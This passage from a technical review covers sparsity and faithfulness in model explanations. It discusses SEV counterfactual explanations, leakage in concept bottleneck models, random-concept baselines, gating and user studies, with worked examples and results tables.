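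In graph classification tasks, a lower average edge weight was associated with a larger gap. In node classification tasks, the association was weaker, and sparsity had no correlation with the first of the two deletion measures. These are correlations, and part of the pattern is built into the measure. Each weight scales the information that passes along its edge, so deleting an edge with a weight near zero can hardly change the result.

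The pattern also does not hold across methods. On the same synthetic dataset, GSAT had an average edge weight of 0.88 and a gap of 0.34, while MEGA was sparser, at 0.57, but had a gap of only 0.06. Within INGENIOUS, lowering a setting that controls how many edges the model tends to keep widened the gap and slightly reduced accuracy. But this setting changes the training as a whole, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

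### Sparse explanations of dense models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, question whether the model needs to be sparse at all. Someone whose loan application was refused wants a short explanation of that decision, and a model that uses every feature may still provide one. Sun and colleagues compare the applicant with a reference person who has typical values and gets the opposite decision. They then count features in two ways:

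- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of the applicant's features that must change to the reference values to reverse the decision.
- SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the applicant's features that, given to the reference person, produce the applicant's decision.

In their example, the applicant rents, has a high-school education and wants a loan of more than $10,000. The reference person has a mortgage and a bachelor's degree and wants $5,000 to $10,000. Giving the reference person the larger loan is enough to make the model predict high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. But the applicant's prediction changes only if the loan amount changes along with either the housing or the education, so SEV⁻ is 2.

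Sun and colleagues report that these numbers are already low in many common types of model, and that training can lower them further without reducing accuracy. Because there is no selector, no code can form. They call the explanations completely faithful, and each one is an exact statement about what the model outputs for certain inputs.

However, it can leave out features the model used. Suppose a model refuses a loan when a risk score exceeds 1.5. One feature of an application adds 1.0 to the score and 19 others add 0.05 each, for a total of 1.95, while the reference person scores 0. Changing only the large feature to its reference value lowers the score to 0.95, so SEV⁻ is 1. But that feature alone would not have caused a refusal. It takes 11 of the small features as well to exceed 1.5, so SEV⁺ is 12.

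The explanation also depends on the choice of reference person, and testing it may require unrealistic combinations of features, as deletion tests can. This kind of explanation suits tables best, because a column has its own meaning and an obvious typical value, while a single pixel usually has neither.

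## Does using fewer concepts make a concept bottleneck model more faithful?

When the final layer of a concept bottleneck model is linear, each class's score is exactly the sum of the non-zero concept contributions and a constant. Using fewer concepts makes this sum easier to check. But the sum is exact whatever the concept scores mean, so it doesn't show that a high score for "black wings" has anything to do with wings.

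### A leak through a single concept

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of crows and ravens, all with black wings, and the model has only one concept, "black wings". The concept is true of every bird, so it cannot help tell the species apart. But the concept network gives every crow a score of 0.9 and every raven a score of 0.8. Both scores are above the usual threshold of 0.5, so every concept prediction counts as correct.

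Now let the final layer compute 100 × (score − 0.85) and answer "crow" when the result is positive:

| Photograph | True value | Concept score | Final output | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crow | 1 | 0.9 | +5 | crow |
| Raven | 1 | 0.8 | −5 | raven |
| Raven, after a user sets the score to 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +15 | crow |

The model classifies every photograph correctly with the shortest possible explanation. But the difference between scores of 0.9 and 0.8 is leakage, because it reveals the species. The last row shows the practical harm this causes when a user confirms that the raven has black wings by setting the score to 1, and the model then misclassifies the bird.

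One remedy is to train the final layer on the true concept values instead of the network's scores. In this example, the layer's inputs would all be ones, so it could do no better than guess. More generally, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that this kind of training tends to minimise leakage but lowers accuracy.

### Random concepts

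Leakage becomes easier as the number of concepts grows. Srivastava and colleagues prove this for concepts with no meaning at all. Suppose an image network describes each image with a vector z of d numbers, and each of k concept scores is a sum of those numbers with random weights. Take any linear classifier w · z + b that works directly on z. A linear layer on top of the random concepts can imitate it with an expected squared error E(k) of at most

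$$E(k) \leq \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 & \text{if } k < d \\ 0 & \text{if } k \geq d \end{cases}$$

where λ_max is the variance of z in the direction in which it varies most.

The final layer can produce only weight vectors that are combinations of the k random directions. On average, these directions capture a share k/d of the squared length of w, so d of them capture all of it. For example, suppose that d = 2 and only $z_1$ matters for the label. If two meaningless concepts have the scores $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$, the final layer can recover $z_1$ by adding half of each score, whatever the concepts are called.

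The standard ResNet50 image network has 2,048 numbers in its final vector, and LF-CBM uses over 4,500 concepts for ImageNet. High accuracy with that many concepts is therefore poor evidence that the concept scores mean anything.

### Accuracy at a fixed NEC

Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same small number of effective concepts (NEC), usually five per class. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that random concepts will fail at this level, because it concerns the total number of concepts, while NEC counts only those each class uses. A model can still select the best five for each class from thousands of random concepts, so how well random concepts do has to be tested by experiment.

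Srivastava and colleagues trained final layers at NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. They report accuracy at 5 and the average over all six levels, from which the average for the other five follows:

| Images and network | NEC | Random concepts (%) | LF-CBM (%) | VLG-CBM (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, CLIP's ResNet50 | 5 | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP's ResNet50 | 10–30 | 43.9 | 64.1 | 63.3 |
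| ImageNet, ResNet50 trained on ImageNet | 5 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 trained on ImageNet | 10–30 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 74.1 |
| Birds, ResNet18 trained on birds | 5 | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| Birds, ResNet18 trained on birds | 10–30 | 74.3 | 72.2 | 75.8 |

On ImageNet, a low NEC helps distinguish LF-CBM's concepts from random ones. With a network trained on ImageNet, LF-CBM is 19 points more accurate than random concepts at an NEC of 5, but only about three points more accurate at higher NECs. A low NEC is much less effective on the bird data, where random concepts reach 68.9% accuracy with five per class, 15 points more than LF-CBM and only seven fewer than VLG-CBM. The image network had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even random sums of its outputs carry information about them. A small NEC makes leakage harder, but the resulting accuracy is meaningful only when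 compared with a random baseline for the same network.

The choice of NEC can also change which model looks best. With CLIP's network, VLG-CBM beats LF-CBM by seven points at an NEC of 5 but trails it slightly at higher values. The published comparison of the Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model with competing models used an NEC of about 29. At that level, a lead of a point or less is almost no evidence that a model's concepts are more meaningful.

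VLG-CBM does have a better basis for its concept scores than similarity to a text. An object detector searches each training photograph for the concepts and draws a box around any it finds, and the concept network learns from these detections. On the bird photographs, about 72% of the detections matched human annotations, and the detector found 97% of the annotated concepts.

However, the detector searches a photograph only for concepts that a language model listed for that photograph's class. If "bronze highlights" is listed for only one species, the detector can mark it present only in photographs of that species. The concept network can then do well by recognising the species instead of the highlights.

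Another experiment suggests that the concept scores depend on more than the named parts. Srivastava and colleagues tested the bird model on Waterbirds, which places the same birds in front of different backgrounds. The accuracy of VLG-CBM, with five concepts per class, fell from 75.79% to 69.83%, and that of an ordinary network fell from 76.70% to the same 69.83%. They count this in VLG-CBM's favour, because the bottleneck did not make the model generalise worse. But a new background doesn't change the bird's features, so if the scores depended only on those features, VLG-CBM should have held up better than the ordinary network, unless the new backgrounds made the features harder to see.

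### Linear models that bypass the bottleneck

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the design of many recent models. If the concept scores are $W_c z$ and the class scores are $W_f W_c z$, the two matrices multiply into one, and the model is equivalent to an ordinary linear classifier on $z$.

To test this, they replaced a sensible list of concepts with nonsense strings such as "yeoxs", and in another case with terms from Roman law. Linear models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. The training included a penalty that favours sparse weights, so such a penalty alone doesn't prevent the problem.

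To fix this, Tapli and colleagues compute the concept scores with a small non-linear network with a hidden layer whose units output zero for negative inputs. With this network, using nonsense strings as concepts lowers accuracy by about 25 points on ImageNet100. They conclude that the new layer forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

That conclusion is too strong, because the last layer of the concept network and the final layer are still two consecutive linear steps, which multiply into one. The hidden units now learn to predict the concept scores, and units that learned to predict nonsense are less useful for classification. Even so, the non-linear model reached 85.5% accuracy with sensible concepts, so a loss of 25 points leaves it at about 60% with nonsense concepts, compared with 1% for guessing.

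Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a list of concepts before training. They take the 100 highest-scoring concepts for each image, convert the scores to shares with softmax and compute the entropy. On ImageNet100, the sensible list had an entropy of 3.66, equivalent to 39 equally strong concepts, against 4.50 for Roman law (90 concepts) and 4.57 for random strings (96 concepts). On the bird data the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for human-written attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The check can expose a useless list, but an image's scores can still be concentrated on the wrong concepts.

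### Are the selected concepts in the picture?

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested the label claim on bird photographs, using data in which people had marked which of 312 attributes each photograph shows. For each photograph, they computed precision, the share of the model's active concepts that people had marked as present. A typical photograph shows about 30 of the attributes, so a random selection would have a precision of about 10%.

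They obtained concept scores in two ways. One was a predictor trained on the human annotations, and the other was CLIP's similarity between the photograph and the name of the attribute. In one experiment, the model simply kept the K concepts with the highest scores:

| K | Trained predictor: accuracy (%) | Trained predictor: precision (%) | CLIP: accuracy (%) | CLIP: precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
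| 4 | 22.6 | 80.3 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| 8 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 28.2 | 21.2 |
| 16 | 47.8 | 67.6 | 34.2 | 19.2 |
| 32 | 60.7 | 54.7 | 43.2 | 17.1 |
| 64 | 70.8 | 38.3 | 50.6 | 14.1 |

Sparsity keeps the highest-ranked concepts, so it helps only if the ranking is good. With the trained predictor, shorter lists describe the bird much more accurately. This is partly because only about 30 concepts are present, so a list of 64 cannot have a precision much above 50%. But the top four concepts are also the most reliable. With CLIP, cutting the list from 64 concepts to four raises precision only from 14% to 22%.

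Models with sparse weights did no better. Panousis and Marcos trained LF-CBM on the same attributes and counted a concept as active when its contribution to the predicted class exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold cut the number of active concepts from about 32 to about five, but precision rose only from 15% to 19%. Precision for Post-hoc CBM, another model with sparse weights, stayed between 10% and 11%, which is what a random selection would achieve.

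A likely reason is that training selects whatever best predicts the class. If a class can have only five concepts, a score that leaks the species helps prediction more than a score that accurately reflects a feature many species share. A strict limit might therefore favour leaky concepts.

The test is unfair to these models in two ways, though. Their designers intended them for much longer lists of concepts, as Panousis and Marcos acknowledge. This measure of precision would also count a concept as a mistake when its absence supports a class, as "not a red crest" can in LF-CBM. On bird photographs, Srivastava and colleagues found that 23% of LF-CBM's top five contributions came from absent concepts, compared with 0.6% of VLG-CBM's.

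High precision doesn't rule out leakage either, since the crow and raven example has leakage at 100% precision. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out more generally that unfaithful concept scores and leakage are separate problems, because concept scores can be unfaithful without leakage, and a final layer can use leaked information even when the scores are faithful.

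### Selecting for each class or for each image

A weight penalty limits each class to a short list of concepts, but the lists differ between classes. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, counted the concepts that affect the score of at least one class for a given image. For VLG-CBM on ImageNet, with an NEC of 5, they found an average of 3,019 concepts per image. The total can be this high because 1,000 classes with five concepts each have 5,000 nonzero weights, which can fall on different concepts.

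The relevant number of concepts depends on which classes are being compared. It takes at most ten concepts to explain why the model preferred "crow" to "raven", but it may take thousands to explain why it preferred "crow" to all 999 other classes.

Schrodi and colleagues reduce the second number with a gate, which switches off most concepts for each image before the final layer. An earlier version of the work, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), used the gate

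$$\max(s_j - o_j,\ 0)$$

where $s_j$ is the score of concept j and $o_j$ is a learned offset. This resembles sparsemax, except that each concept has its own threshold, which stays the same for every image. The gate can therefore let through any number of concepts, including none. A penalty on its output keeps that number small.

The table gives accuracy and the average number of concepts that affected the result for an image. Both versions of their model also have a penalty on the weights:

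| Model | ImageNet (%) | Concepts | Birds (%) | Concepts | Scenes (%) | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 80.9 | – | 76.7 | – | 53.7 | – |
| LF-CBM | 78.1 | 4,238 | 74.4 | 212 | 50.7 | 1,820 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, no gate | 79.6 | 3,000 | 74.6 | 200 | 51.9 | 1,825 |
| Schrodi and colleagues, gate | 79.0 | 21 | 74.6 | 81 | 50.9 | 51 |

The gate cut the number of concepts on ImageNet from 3,000 to 21 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. In the 2025 version, a gate that keeps a fixed number of the highest scores worked best, and 42 concepts affected the result for an average ImageNet image.

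These concepts start without names. Schrodi and colleagues find them by breaking down the image network's internal vectors, and illustrate each with the image crops that match it best. As a check, they removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, and the matching concept's score fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25. The blade therefore accounted for about half of the score, and the rest came from something else in the picture.

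Gates bring back a problem from models that select from the raw input, where the selection itself can contain the answer. The gate of Schrodi and colleagues depends only on the concept scores and one offset per concept, which leaves little room for a code. Panousis and Marcos use a more flexible kind, which computes every gate from CLIP's whole image vector and learns from the class labels. They trained it with three different sparsity penalties, known as ℓ0, ℓ1 and Bernoulli. With the larger of their two CLIP networks, the results on birds were:

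| Concept scores | Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Active concepts | Precision (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | ℓ0 | 83.2 | 51 | 15.3 |
| CLIP | ℓ1 | 68.8 | 8 | 17.5 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4 | 14 | 18.2 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ0 | 80.0 | 49 | 33.9 |
| Trained predictor | ℓ1 | 77.3 | 18 | 47.4 |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5 | 11 | 53.8 |

The most accurate model had the lowest precision. It classified 83.2% of the birds correctly using about 51 concepts, of which roughly eight were in the picture. Keeping the 64 concepts with the highest CLIP scores, without a learned gate, gave only 50.6% accuracy. The learned gate may have selected more useful concepts, but its pattern of open and closed gates could also have conveyed the species to the final layer. An evaluator trained on random selections, like the one that exposed one-pixel explanations of handwritten digits, could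 distinguish between these possibilities.

### One concept or several similar ones

Schrodi and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their models relied too heavily on a single concept, which they attribute in the 2024 version to the weight penalty. They added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen concepts during training so that the final layer has to base its decision on several. This sometimes raised accuracy as well.

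An explanation can be faithful even when the model relies heavily on one concept. If the final layer uses only "yellow head", an explanation that lists only "yellow head" is correct about that layer. But an error in that one score can then change the prediction, and if the score leaks information beyond the concept, the whole prediction can depend on that information. Dropout makes the model less fragile by spreading its reliance over more concepts, which also makes the explanation longer.

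A related difficulty arises when two concepts nearly always occur together, such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat". Both VLG-CBM and the model of Schrodi and colleagues use the elastic net, a penalty that combines the absolute values of the weights with their squares:

$$\alpha \sum_j |w_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_j w_j^2$$

Suppose the two concepts have identical scores and their weights for the class must add up to 2. The first term is the same however the final layer divides that weight. The second term is smallest when the split is equal, but Schrodi and colleagues set α to 0.99, so it has little effect. The penalty is 1.99 for weights of 1 and 1, and 2.00 for weights of 2 and 0.

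A tiny difference between the concepts can therefore decide the matter. If the scores for "yellow head" are 1% larger, the best weights for the same total effect are about 1.49 and 0.50. If they are 2% larger, "yellow head" gets all the weight and "yellow throat" gets exactly zero. A slightly different set of training photographs could reverse the result, with almost no change in the predictions. As with the bedroom count in the house-price model, the missing concept could still be informative. (The Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model probably has the opposite tendency, since it computes weights from the concepts' texts, and near-synonyms will tend to enter a list together.)

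These experiments don't show how often this happens in practice, because they compare averages rather than individual lists of concepts. For instance, Panousis and Marcos trained one of their models five times and found that precision varied by less than one percentage point. The lists were about equally precise each time, but they could still have contained different concepts.

### Reducing leakage directly

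Some researchers try to remove leakage without shortening the list. Moreau and colleagues work with news articles and their photographs, and adopt two measures from earlier research. Write t for a concept's true value, s for the model's score and y for the label. I(a; b) is the mutual information between two quantities, and H is entropy. The leakage from the label into a concept is the following fraction, or zero if the fraction is negative:

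$$\frac{I(s; y) - I(t; y)}{H(y)}$$

In the crow and raven example, the true value contains no information about the species and the score contains one bit, which is all there is to know. The leakage is therefore 1. The second measure does the same for pairs of concepts, and counts only the information that two scores share beyond what their true values share:

$$\frac{I(s_1; s_2) - I(t_1; t_2)}{\sqrt{H(s_1)\,H(s_2)}}$$

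Moreau and colleagues studied an ordinary concept bottleneck model that was almost as accurate as a model without a bottleneck (98.1% against 98.5%). They found that poorly scored concepts leaked more information about the label, and that the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together. They therefore added the square of the difference in the first formula to the training loss. They also replaced the final layer's single weight per concept with a learned curve, so the contributions still add up to the class score, but a reader has to consult a curve instead of a number. They report that their model had the best balance of accuracy, concept scoring and low leakage among the models they compared.

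Penalising only the first kind of leakage can miss label information that concepts reveal in combination. Suppose one concept's score is the label plus a large amount of noise, and another's is the same noise alone. Each score reveals little or nothing about the label, so the penalty is small, but subtracting the second from the first gives the label exactly. The second measure would detect the shared noise, but Moreau and colleagues leave it out of the loss because they expect it to fall along with the first. They also use similarity scores from other networks as the "true" concept values, so any leakage in those scores goes unmeasured.

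Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the information that concept scores contain about the image while preserving their information about the label. They tested this on six families of concept bottleneck model and three benchmarks, and report consistent improvements over the unmodified versions, including more reliable corrections by users. The penalty should remove details of the image that don't affect the label. It is less likely to remove a leak like the one between crows and ravens, because that leak is information about the label.

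*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage should be eliminated. If the list of concepts is incomplete, an accurate model needs information that the concepts don't cover. For example, a model whose only concept is "black wings" can tell crows from ravens only through leakage. The paper calls leakage benign when the concept scores supply the missing information and keep it in a separate component, so that a user can correct a concept without disturbing that information.

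This argument matters for sparsity because shorter concept lists are more often incomplete. When the concept network and the final layer train together, a strict limit on the number of concepts may lead the network to encode more information in each score. VLG-CBM fixes its concept scores before training the final layer, so the limit cannot affect them.

### User studies and corrections

The user studies so far measure whether people find explanations convincing. Srivastava and colleagues showed crowdworkers the five concepts that contributed most in VLG-CBM and in one of two other models, LF-CBM or LM4CV, and asked which explanation was more reasonable. Each comparison used 200 images. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference, VLG-CBM averaged 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV. The standard deviation was 1.54, which means many people preferred the other model's explanation.

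Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people a model's active concepts and their contributions, and asked whether the model had classified a bird correctly. Each person rated 30 cases on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). The average rating was 0.79 for models with trained predictors and −0.03 for those with CLIP scores.

Across the eight models in the study, average trust correlated at 0.94 with precision, 0.63 with sparsity and −0.47 with accuracy. It correlated at 0.97 with Clarity, a score that combines all three. People evidently trusted explanations more for naming the right features than for being short. But average trust does not show whether people could tell right predictions from wrong ones, and they would probably also trust a leaky model with sensible labels.

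Correcting the concept scores would test faithfulness more directly, and the bird data already include the human annotations needed to do it. Researchers could keep one concept network unchanged, train final layers on it with NECs of 5, 10 and 30, and replace wrong scores with the annotated values. If using fewer concepts made the model more faithful, correcting the scores should fix a larger share of its mistakes at an NEC of 5 than at 30.
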